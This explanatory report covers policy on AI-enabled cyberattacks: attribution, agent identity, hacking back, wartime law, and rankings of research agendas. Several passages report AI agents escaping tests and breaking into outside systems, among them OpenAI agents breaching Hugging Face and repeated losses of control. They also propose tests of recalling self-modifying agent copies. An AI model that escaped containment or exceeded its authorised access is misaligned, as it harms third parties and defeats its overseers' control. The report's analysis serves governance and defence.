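Language models could play the same games thousands of times at little cost, but their results are useful only if they predict what people do. Researchers should have several current models play games that people have already played, reword the instructions, and check whether the same pattern appears each time. If a model escalates under one wording and negotiates under another, it is a poor substitute for a human player and would be a dangerous adviser.

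To test whether an autonomous agent's makers can recall it, engineers could release harmless copies in a closed network, disconnect some, and order all of them to stop. They should measure how many copies keep running and for how long, including after the agent has changed its own software. A state that can't stop every copy in that test has no good reason to believe it could stop every copy on the internet.

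## How can attackers be identified and restrained?

Investigators can often work out which group carried out a cyberattack, but this may take months, and showing whom the group was working for is harder. AI both helps and hinders investigators. Restraining attackers is harder still, because states' promises about cyberattacks are mostly voluntary and difficult to check, and many criminals live in countries that won't arrest them.

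### How attribution works

Investigators start with technical traces, such as the malicious code, the internet addresses it contacted and the hours when the attackers were active. Each is weak evidence alone, because attackers can copy code, hijack other people's computers and work at night. Investigators also look at habits, such as a group's usual targets and how it moves through a network. They give a name such as Vapor Panda to a set of intrusions that seem to come from the same attackers, but linking those attackers to a government is a separate step.

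Attackers can fake the clues that investigators use to identify them. The malware in the 2018 Winter Olympics attack, which American prosecutors blamed on Russian officers, contained a feature that matched a North Korean group's work. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the feature didn't fit the rest of the program, so someone had probably planted it.

Clues that agree are convincing only if they are independent. Suppose two groups seem equally likely to be responsible for an attack, and investigators find three clues, each four times as likely to appear if the first group did it. If the clues are independent, the probability that the first group did it is 98% (64 to 1). But if the attackers copied all three from one published report about that group, together they count for no more than one clue, and the probability is at most 80%.

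Intelligence agencies can sometimes collect evidence that a victim can't. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and used a security camera to watch people enter the group's offices. Such evidence can settle who was responsible for an attack, but publishing it would show the attackers how to avoid being watched again.

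Naming the attacker is a political choice, and a government may keep quiet to protect a source or because it has no response ready. After an attack on Britain's benefits system in late November 2026, ministers said within days that the hackers had used AI tools, but wouldn't name a culprit. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the prime minister inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature. It seems to be getting easier to identify the kind of tool used in an attack than to identify who used it.

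### What AI changes for investigators

AI gives many groups the same tools and removes the personal style that can help identify an attacker. If a model writes the code and its comments, they reflect the model's style, and the attacker can ask for comments in any language.

One person can also run many agents. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts. They argue that identity and accountability become much harder to trace at that scale.

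AI agents try many things and often leave records of their work. Companies that provide models may hold logs of who paid for an account and what instructions that person gave. Investigators could use these logs to learn whether an intruder wanted to copy files or destroy them.

An AI company's logs don't help if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, and they may lead investigators to the wrong person if the account was stolen. Investigators may also be unable to get the logs. For example, American investigators can't easily compel DeepSeek, whose model Vapor Panda used, to share its records.

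Nobody has a good public measure of how often cyberattacks are attributed correctly, because the attacker's identity is rarely confirmed. Researchers could measure accuracy by staging attacks themselves. Professional testers would attack a cyber range (a simulated network used for training and testing), some with AI agents and some without, and some would imitate another group. Analysts would then receive the evidence and give a probability for each suspect. If the analysts were right in only 60% of the cases where they claimed to be 90% sure, governments should be much slower to retaliate.

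### Giving agents an identity

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems so that people dealing with an agent could find out what it is and who is responsible for it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues described how a person could formally delegate limited powers to an agent.

Digital signatures can make an AI agent's identity hard to forge. The agent's provider uses a secret key to sign each request the agent sends. A website checks the signature with a matching public key, which confirms that the request came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody altered it. A second signed statement could name the person the agent works for and what it may do, such as read a hospital's appointment list but not change it.

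Criminals won't sign their attacks, so digital signatures mainly help defenders by letting honest agents prove who they are. A website can then restrict unsigned automated traffic. An attacker could still steal a key or make an agent look like a person using a browser. Strict identity checks on everyone would also take anonymity from people who need it, such as dissidents. One compromise is an identifier that can be traced to its owner only under a court order.

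Researchers also study watermarks, hidden patterns that identify the model that produced a text. An attacker who runs the model privately can leave the watermark out, and other attackers can try to remove it by having another model rewrite the text. A watermark also doesn't show who instructed the model. Before governments require either method, researchers should test how many simulated attackers it exposes when some use stolen keys, and how many honest users it blocks.

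### The UN norms

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave on computer networks in peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. All UN members later endorsed the norms, which don't prohibit spying. In July 2025 states agreed to replace a temporary working group on the subject with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

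Outsiders can see that a power station has failed, but they can't always tell who caused the failure or whether it was intentional. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that international governance lacks measurement tools, agreement on norms and enforcement. For example, they say there is no accepted way to compare a six-hour blackout with a destroyed substation. They propose comparing how fast an attack does damage with how fast the victim recovers. This is a sensible measure of harm but an awkward legal limit, because the same attack might be acceptable against a well-prepared country and forbidden against a poor one.

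The norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for cyberattacks may be the easiest to check. The UN has a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. Once a victim reports a server to the country where it is located, that country can no longer say it didn't know. Researchers could record when each report arrived, whether anyone replied and when the attacks stopped. A state that ignored nearly every report would struggle to deny that it tolerates attackers.

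Attributions from an independent group of experts could also be more credible than accusations from a rival government. *Stateless Attribution* (RAND, 2017) proposed such a group. Its members would need access to evidence that companies and intelligence agencies prefer to keep secret, and nobody has shown how much of it the group could do without.

### Promises between the United States and China

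After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful if an agent escapes or an intrusion looks like the start of an attack, but each side can check only whether the other answers. If one side says its agent got out of control, the other can't tell whether that is true or an excuse.

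The two governments could run exercises with invented incidents and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Researchers could also study what evidence would make an explanation believable. If a state sent its rival an instruction that shut down the agent, this would show that the state wanted the attack to stop, but not that it had released the agent by accident.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written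 statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Even a written promise to keep humans involved would be hard to verify and might mean little. Some agents in the attacks with ARTEX issued 1,500 commands an hour, which would leave a person 2.4 seconds to approve each one. A more useful rule would require a person to approve the target and the intended effect, and to keep a record that nobody can alter. Engineers would need to develop a way for inspectors to check these records without learning military secrets.

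Outsiders can track known cyberattacks after an agreement to limit them, but may not be able to tell whether the agreement caused any decline. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye found that known break-ins by China-based groups had fallen from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began about a year before the agreement, so other causes must explain part of it. The groups may also have become harder to detect.

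### The British proposal

Burnham wants leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He made the appeal after the attack on the benefits system, but his main concern was that people could lose control of AI. As of early December 2026, the compact was a proposal that bound no country.

An international agreement could restrain cyberattacks if outsiders could check whether each country was complying. For example, countries could promise that when an AI agent breaks into an outside system, its developer will report the break-in within three days and keep the agent's records for a year. Victims would know about some of the break-ins, so inspectors could compare victims' reports with developers' reports. Nobody could tell when a country had broken a general promise to keep AI under human control,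 though such a promise would be easier to sign.

### Criminals in other countries

Hacking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, but police can't make arrests abroad. Third Way's *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* describes a case against members of a group accused of targeting more than 100 American companies and stealing over 15 million customers' card records. The case took years and involved dozens of national and international bodies, but it affected only one part of the group.

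Treaties can speed up requests for evidence. The Budapest Convention of 2001 does this for its members, which don't include Russia or China. A UN convention that opened for signature in October 2025 could cover more countries, but human rights groups fear that governments will use its broad powers against critics.

Treaties do little to restrain a gang that a government wants to shelter. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, Russia arrested members of REvil, the gang that the FBI blamed for the attack on the meat processor JBS. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its cooperation with the United States broke down. The arrests suggest that Russia could have acted earlier and that its willingness to act depended on politics.

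Police can still disrupt a gang's business from abroad. In February 2024 a British-led operation seized the websites of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about a third that year. Better backups and more victims refusing to pay probably contributed too.

### Firms that sell hacking

Some companies sell spyware and hacking services, mostly to governments. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit irresponsible use of these tools. More than 20 governments have supported its voluntary code of practice, which calls for export controls and for oversight of the agencies that buy the tools. Outsiders can check whether a country has such rules, but they can seldom find out whom its agencies hack.

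Courts have been more forceful. In 2025 an American judge barred the Israeli company NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp, because NSO had hacked about 1,400 WhatsApp users. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, though the judge cut most of the damages. In a case against Bahrain, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that foreign states don't have immunity from civil claims for hacking people in the United Kingdom (cited in WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations*, 2026).

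AI could make controls on companies less effective, because a few people using AI agents may be able to provide services that used to require a large staff. Free tools such as ARTEX have no seller to license. A rule broad enough to cover them would also cover the tools that honest penetration testers use. Negotiators made this mistake with export controls in 2013. Restricting how people use a tool is probably more promising than restricting the tool itself.

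### May a company strike back?

American companies may monitor and defend their own networks and share warnings with each other and the government, but they may not break into an attacker's computers on their own authority. According to Lawfare, Congress kept operations against an attacker's systems off limits when it passed a law on sharing such information in 2015. The law is uncertain for measures that fall between defending a network and breaking into an attacker's. A legal analysis quoted in Schneier's *On Hacking Back* (2025) finds that purely defensive measures are lawful if they affect only the victim's own system or data, and that damaging the hacker's system is probably illegal without government authorisation.

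In August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered officials to set up a programme that authorises vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. Officials must approve each operation in writing and supervise it. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. A company that hits an American target by mistake must stop at once and report it. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

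Companies in the new programme work as government contractors, which does not give them a right to retaliate. A separate bill from Senator Mike Lee would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a country's enemies, but it had stalled by September (Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*). In mid-October officials were still choosing the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

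The main argument for private help is that the government lacks capacity. Tom Uren argues, in an article that Hardy cites, that the FBI can pursue only the most important gangs and that the NSA and the military have other priorities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is unsure whether the programme is a step forward but considers the status quo unsustainable. Pearl, in *Back & Forth 4*, goes further and supports authorising private groups to hack back, because existing efforts have proved insufficient. AI agents strengthen the capacity argument, because attackers who use them can multiply their attempts much faster than the FBI can hire staff.

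The main argument against letting companies hack back is that they may hit the wrong target. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* points out that attackers often work through rented cloud services and other people's hacked routers. If analysts misidentify 5% of the computers they plan to disable, an operation against 200 will hit about ten that belong to someone else. Even a correctly identified server may be connected to uninvolved ones.

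A company could also provoke a state. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *To Hack Back or Not Hack Back* warns of escalation and of blurring the line between civilians and combatants. The programme excludes groups that a foreign government wholly directs, but the Center's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* notes that it can include criminals who receive state support. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes an attack easier to approve when officials know little about the group, which is a poor rule when shared AI tools make attribution harder. The country where the group is based may also regard the operation as an interstate attack, since the company acts for the American government.

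Hardy doubts that the programme will attract the right companies. It offers them no obvious profit, and its legal basis is a law enforcement exception that no court has tested for private contractors. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* expects new business for some companies but warns them of unforeseen liabilities and retaliation.

Private retaliation without approval seems too dangerous, since the company would choose the target and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on strangers. The supervised programme is worth a small trial. Officials could list gangs that meet the criteria, choose at random which to disrupt first, and compare how many victims each gang had over the next six months. They should also count harm to third parties and attacks on the companies that took part. Before a company uses AI agents, it should show on a cyber range that the agents attack only approved targets,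 even when an unapproved one would be easier to attack.

### A civilian who launches an agent in wartime

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in the fighting. The usual test comes from influential but non-binding guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009. The civilian's act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other.

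*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) explains that AI agents mainly complicate the requirement of direct causation. A civilian can meet this requirement by causing the harm in one step or by playing an essential part in a specific, coordinated operation. Planting a mine or helping to steer a drone qualifies, but designing or financing weapons does not, even if the attack would have been impossible without that contribution.

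A volunteer who uses a chatbot to help write an attack program and then runs it is clearly taking a direct part, as is one who approves each step of an agent's attack. A volunteer who gives an agent a military goal, launches it and leaves it to run is harder to classify. The agent then makes the decisions over hours or days, so the harm is many steps from the launch, and there is no operation by other people for the volunteer to join. Saito and colleagues conclude that the test would treat this volunteer like a weapons designer, who keeps their protection, and that this conflicts with the purpose of the rule.

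They propose recording how much the person decided at launch.

| Level | What the person specifies | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing |
| 2 | Target and general method | The exact technique |
| 3 | One target and the desired effect | The method |
| 4 | A group of targets, such as one installation | Which of them to attack, and how |
| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and execution |

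Saito and colleagues consider levels 1 and 2 easy to classify, levels 3 and 4 debatable, and level 5 unworkable under the present test. But they assign level 5 to a hypothetical volunteer who names a military supplier whose network the agent should attack, and this case looks closer to level 4. The volunteer has chosen the victim and the harm, and someone who plants a mine may know less about who will step on it. They reply that the mine only carries out a decision already made, whereas the agent makes new ones. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should protect the person who launched the agent.

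Whether launching an AI agent counts as direct participation in hostilities could affect many people. Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks in 2022. If launching an agent does count, an enemy may lawfully target the volunteer for some period, but the present test doesn't make clear when that period ends, because the agent may run for days after the volunteer has stopped working. Whether or not it counts, the volunteer could still be prosecuted for hacking, and the civilians whose services fail are no better protected.

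Companies that host agents could log the level of each launch. These logs wouldn't cover volunteers who run agents on their own computers, and a user could split a broad goal into several narrow requests. Researchers could give lawyers from different countries the same logs and see whether they reach the same classification. If the lawyers often disagree, soldiers can't be expected to apply the rule under fire.

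### When a developer's own agent breaks in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones.

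California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed earlier signs of their escape and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

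The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty escapes would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 tests, but 0.001% in 8 million. A low rate would not excuse ignoring warnings, but a court needs to know both the number of escapes and the number of tests to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

The security consultant Joseph Steinberg told Lake that the owners of an AI system that hacks should face criminal charges, since they also take its profits. He is right that an agent's autonomy shouldn't excuse the company that built and ran it. But the main American law against hacking generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent escapes from a test. Civil liability fits these cases better because a court can hold a company liable for carelessness and make it pay the victims. Criminal charges make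 more sense for a company that knew an agent was attacking someone and let it continue.

Judges would then have to decide what counts as careful. In October, American agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on isolating models during tests and stopping escapes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A court could use this guidance to judge later incidents, but it would be unfair to hold a test in July to that standard. Researchers could help by trying the recommended controls against capable agents and publishing how often each control fails.

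Responsibility is less clear when a customer launches the agent. A customer that ordered the attack should bear most of the responsibility. If the customer gave a harmless task and the agent broke into another company to complete it, the developer may be more to blame, unless the customer had switched off the agent's safeguards. Courts will need the original instructions, the agent's actions and any warnings to tell these cases apart. Requiring developers to keep these records would help, especially if a court could assume that any deleted records would have counted against the company that deleted them.

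## Which research should come first?

Nobody has published a ranking of all the research that could reduce harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The most detailed agenda mainly concerns the security of AI companies and their systems. Other agendas rank dangers, or list research ideas without ranking them. Most include better protection for model weights, but few cover how to keep a cyberattack from leading to war. The choice between a quick project with modest benefits and a slow one that might prevent more harm depends on how soon much stronger AI arrives and on which harms matter most, so none of these agendas can settle it.

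### A ranking of 68 projects

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 experts to an interview, spoke to five, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then discussed the list at a workshop and proposed more ideas. After the researchers merged duplicates, the experts scored the 68 projects from 1 to 5 for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers counted existing efforts in public sources, leaving out student projects and anything else too small to make real progress.

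Nobody scored cost-effectiveness directly. The researchers calculated it:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. The formula splits the credit equally among all efforts, so a project scores half as much if one other group is already working on it, and a tenth as much if nine are. That is a fair starting point for researchers who know nothing about the quality of the other efforts. But if the nine existing efforts are weak, a good new one may deserve far more than a tenth of the credit.

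The table shows eight of the projects. Importance can range from −10 to 100.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.9 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence shared with AI developers | 46.8 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 46.0 (3rd) | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 (4th) | 0.02 |
| Audits of AI companies' security | 36.8 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
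| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.5 | 0.59 (7th) |
| Specifications for test attacks on AI developers | 18.0 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Public hub of AI security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 (1st) |

The hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness although it had the lowest importance of the 20 projects with detailed published scores. It would take little effort and had few competitors, so the formula divided its importance by only about 4, compared with about 260 for the deterrence strategy. A hub is worth setting up because it would take so little effort, but it is unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

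Incident sharing appears in the top ten of both published lists, but the entry combines three projects with different strengths. Sharing government intelligence with AI developers scored high on importance and low on cost-effectiveness. Writing protocols for incident reports scored higher on cost-effectiveness but lower on importance. An organisation for sharing warnings across the industry ranked seventh on importance and had a cost-effectiveness of only 0.08. Funding the protocols may not bring the benefits of sharing government intelligence.

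Audits of AI companies' security were the only individual project in the top ten on both measures, by the original scores. The agenda's table of the ten most cost-effective areas omits them, even though they were among the strongest results.

### One expert could have changed the winner

Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' scores before averaging them. A 1 became −10, a 2 became 0, a 3 became 1, a 4 became 10 and a 5 became 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. They based these values on the descriptions of each score in the guide the experts used.

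The deterrence strategy ranked first, but only nine of the 14 experts scored it. This follows from its published average and spread, which fit only one set of scores: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one expert had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to seventh place.

The conversion also affects the ranking. On the original scale, the reconstructed averages are 4.0 for the deterrence strategy, 4.4 for confidential computing and 4.3 for sharing government intelligence. Plain averages would put the deterrence strategy joint seventh among the ten projects that scored highest on importance.

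The conversion could still be right, because if a 5 meant ten times as much as a 4 to the experts, plain averages would hide that. Some experts seem to think deterrence is vital, while others seem to think it is of middling importance. They agreed much more about confidential computing, which everyone who scored it rated 4 or 5. A funder who wants a project that most experts support should probably prefer confidential computing, while one who thinks the four enthusiasts understand the danger best should prefer deterrence.

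### Who chose the experts, and who might profit

The researchers recruited experts mostly through professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent people who already know each other and share assumptions. They also counted only public work, which is a particular problem for deterrence and intelligence sharing, where governments may be doing a lot in secret.

Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three own part of it. They disclosed that several recommendations, including those on audits, test attacks, security standards and public investment, could expand the company's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The agenda's work on permissions, risk management and formal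 verification for agents closely matches that business.

To offset these interests, RAND had the paper examined by independent reviewers with no financial stake in the organisations its recommendations could affect. After reading the disclosures, they assessed whether the methods could favour the authors' businesses and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Such a review can catch a leading question or an unsupported claim, but it can't show how a different group of experts would have voted. A team with no commercial interest could test that by having new experts score the same 68 projects. The results for audits and test attacks most need repeating, because both scored well and would benefit Irregular. The scores may still be right, since a company that sells audits may have chosen that business because it thinks audits are important.

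### What the ranking leaves out

The agenda covers AI security, which mostly means protecting AI systems, the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. Research on making AI write safer code ranked fifth in importance and would help everyone who uses software. But none of the agenda's 18 final areas covers installing patches on hospital machines or restoring a city's water after an attack. Those problems became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, after the experts voted.

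Only the deterrence strategy deals directly with conflict between states, and its purpose is to protect American AI. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to study how rivals would interpret different American policies and whether a response could cause escalation. But they treat escalation mainly as a danger that a good strategy should avoid.

Their proposal for "implications analysis" could help more with the question of war. Researchers would build a database of past cyber operations that records each attacker's aims and abilities, the target's defences, the political situation and what happened afterwards. They could then study which new abilities are likely to cause serious harm, and which attackers are likely to cause it with them. Experts gave this an importance of only 13.2, perhaps because a database doesn't stop attacks by itself. That seems too low, because without something like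 it, other projects have to guess which attacks lead to the worst outcomes.

### Agendas from Singapore, Washington and Berkeley

The organisers of the 2026 Singapore agenda circulated a draft, collected comments in writing and at a two-day meeting in May, and kept the points with broad support. Nobody scored anything, and the contributors did not all agree on what should come first. Their cyber priorities are:

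- better models of how attackers might use AI, and harder tests of its hacking ability
- tools that favour defenders, and faster patching
- monitoring of groups of AI agents
- tests of open-weight models after deliberate retraining for harm
- shared reports of serious incidents

The contributors left policy research out of the main agenda, so the agenda has no counterpart to the deterrence strategy. American and Chinese contributors both had to accept the text, so it was also unlikely to recommend research on how one country could threaten the other. Its strength is identifying work that rivals can do together. The contributors compare sharing incident reports to the way competing aircraft makers pool accident data.

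They also concede that developers could have prevented some recent AI incidents with existing methods. This is a good reason to first study why organisations don't use the defences they already have, and only then pay for new ones.

The Federation of American Scientists published eight policy options after its July 2025 meeting in Washington, without ranking them or asking participants to endorse them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, funded the work and helped bring the experts together. One option is to develop plans and exercises for AI-enabled cyber crises, because existing plans are designed for slower attacks run by people. Another is to hire government staff who can explain what a new model's abilities mean for public safety. The list predates the attacks by AI agents in autumn 2026, so it is a weak guide to what became urgent then.

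*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, has much more about conflict between states. It is aimed at American national security specialists and AI governance researchers, and contains about 400 research questions in four main scenarios. The team rated the danger of war in each by its own judgement:

| Scenario | Danger of war |
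|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development, then use them | Low |
| Private companies continue with little government control | Medium |
| The United States races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High |
| Countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage | High |

The team thinks that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe, and it favours the first scenario. A reader who thinks a worldwide halt is unattainable has less reason to follow its priorities. But many of the questions are useful whatever the reader's view, such as whether an AI project's security can be strong enough to keep out criminals yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project, and whether such sabotage would lead to further escalation. The team admits that many of its questions are one or two steps away from a well-defined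 project.

Research priorities can change quickly. In 2023 a writer on an effective altruism forum listed ten cybersecurity risks related to AI. The writer's top priority was to prevent the theft of AI models and regulate which ones developers could release openly, followed by reducing the danger from insiders at AI companies. Both still look important. But the writer treated the escape of an AI system with strong hacking skills as a problem for future models, and several models escaped from tests in 2026. The list also did not mention that AI might find flaws faster than people could repair them.

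### What 272 experts fear

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously and could change their answers after reading each other's reasons. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, but this limit did not apply when they named their main concerns.

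Experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 12%. About 27% of the experts put this category among their top three concerns, more than for any other risk.

The study is good evidence that these experts are worried, but weak evidence that they are worried about cyberattacks in particular. Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks in the same category as biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, so an expert who fears only engineered diseases would also rate the category highly.

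A "catastrophe" could also mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, about ten times the cost of NotPetya. These two thresholds are equally bad only if a death is valued at about $100,000, far less than rich countries normally spend to prevent one. Some experts may have been thinking of an extremely expensive attack that killed few people.

The experts may also overestimate the danger. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

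The fall from 21% to 12% suggests the experts think precautions would help a lot. But each expert imagined a different set of precautions, and the study did not compare them, so it can't show whether patching, vetting or diplomacy would help most. At least eight of the study's co-authors also contributed to the Singapore agenda, so any agreement between the two is not fully independent.

### Where the agendas agree and differ

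The table leaves out Saeri and colleagues, who ranked dangers and not research.

| Topic | Gekker and colleagues | Singapore agenda | Federation of American Scientists | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | 2023 forum list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Several areas, including two technical protections | Not a cyber priority | Security standards | How to secure weights and research secrets | First priority |
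| Sharing information about incidents | Second on importance | A cyber priority | Part of building government expertise | Plans for AI emergencies | Absent |
| Testing AI models | Test attacks, and links from abilities to harm | Harder tests, including of retrained open-weight models | Tests before release | Forecasts of AI abilities | Tests to decide which models developers may release openly |
| Defending ordinary software | Safer AI-written code | Defensive tools and faster patching | Public money for defensive AI | Doubts that defence is enough | More reliable AI defences |
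| Conflict between states | 1 of 18 areas | Not a cyber priority | 1 of 8 options | Runs through the whole agenda | 1 of 10 risks |

Protecting model weights and testing models have the broadest support among the research agendas. But the agendas share experts and assumptions, and most come from people who already work on AI. A panel of hospital technicians and water engineers might have put spare equipment or staff training first.

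Technical defence gets far more attention than conflict between states. Nine of the 18 areas in Gekker and colleagues' agenda concern security engineering or the control of AI agents, and only one concerns deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is the exception, but it mainly covers states competing to build or stop advanced AI. No agenda gives a high rank to research on how a government might mistake spying for an attack, or on how two governments could stop a cyber crisis from getting worse. This doesn't show that such research is less valuable, and it may partly reflect who took part, since experts tend to propose work in their own field.

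### Scoring three projects

A funder therefore has to compare projects that no agenda has compared. Gekker and colleagues' formula is a useful start, but it leaves out how soon a project pays off and whether it could help attackers. A fuller score could be:

score = harm prevented × chance of success × chance that nobody else would do it × timeliness − harm from helping attackers

Consider three very different projects:

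- a laboratory that tests patches for hospitals and water companies
- a sealed device that stores and runs a model's weights
- exercises in which American and Chinese officials practise handling an AI agent's intrusion into a nuclear warning network

All the numbers below are invented. Harm is measured in points, and at first a point of harm from crime counts the same as a point from war.

| | Patch laboratory | Sealed device | Crisis exercises |
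|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from crime prevented if it works | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Harm from war prevented if it works | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that nobody else would do it | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Time until it is ready | 9 months | 4 years | 9 months |
| Harm from helping attackers | 2 (crime) | 0 | 2 (war) |

If the laboratory's records leaked, attackers could learn which machines go longest without patches. A hostile government could learn from the exercises which intrusions its rival fears most.

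Timeliness depends on when strong AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose a project keeps its full value if it is ready before then, and only a tenth if it is late. If strong AI is five years away, all three are ready in time:

- laboratory: 60 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 2 = 16
- device: 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0 = 20
- exercises: 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 − 2 = 14

The device comes first, because it would prevent a lot of both kinds of harm and has a fair chance of working.

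### When the order changes

The next table shows what happens if strong AI arrives in one year, and if the funder counts each point of harm from war three times.

| | Patch laboratory | Sealed device | Crisis exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, war and crime count equally | 16 | **20** | 14 |
| One year, war and crime count equally | **16** | 2 | 14 |
| Five years, war counts triple | 22 | 36 | **42** |
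| One year, war counts triple | 22 | 4 | **42** |

Each of the three projects ranks first under at least one set of assumptions. A shorter deadline rules out the device project but doesn't affect the other two. Greater concern about war favours the exercises, even though they are the least likely to succeed.

A funder can choose between projects without being certain about the deadline. If war and crime count equally, the device is a better choice than the laboratory only if the chance of having five years rather than one is above 78%. Similar reasoning probably applies beyond these three projects. A quick project loses little if strong AI turns out to be far away, but a slow one may lose nearly all its value if strong AI is close. Funders who are unsure about the date should therefore lean towards quick projects.

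The deadline also affects how much more weight a funder must give to harm from war than to harm from crime before the exercises come first. With five years left, a point of harm from war must count more than twice as much as a point from crime. With one year left, about 1.2 times as much is enough, because the device is no longer a serious alternative.

Cost can change the order again. Suppose the laboratory costs $20 million, the device $200 million and the exercises $2 million. In the first case, the laboratory and the exercises together score 30 points for $22 million, while the device scores 20 for $200 million, so a small funder should choose the laboratory and the exercises. A government that can afford all three should not put off the device for long, because a four-year project has to start within a year to be ready in five.

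Some projects should get no money, however neglected they are. Suppose training an AI agent specifically to attack would prevent 40 points of harm if it succeeded, and that there is a 50% chance it would succeed and a 50% chance that nobody else would do it. The project would then prevent 10 points of harm on average. If there is also a 15% chance of a leak that would help attackers cause 100 points of harm, the project would cause 15 points on average, which is more than it prevents. Other researchers may have avoided it for that reason.

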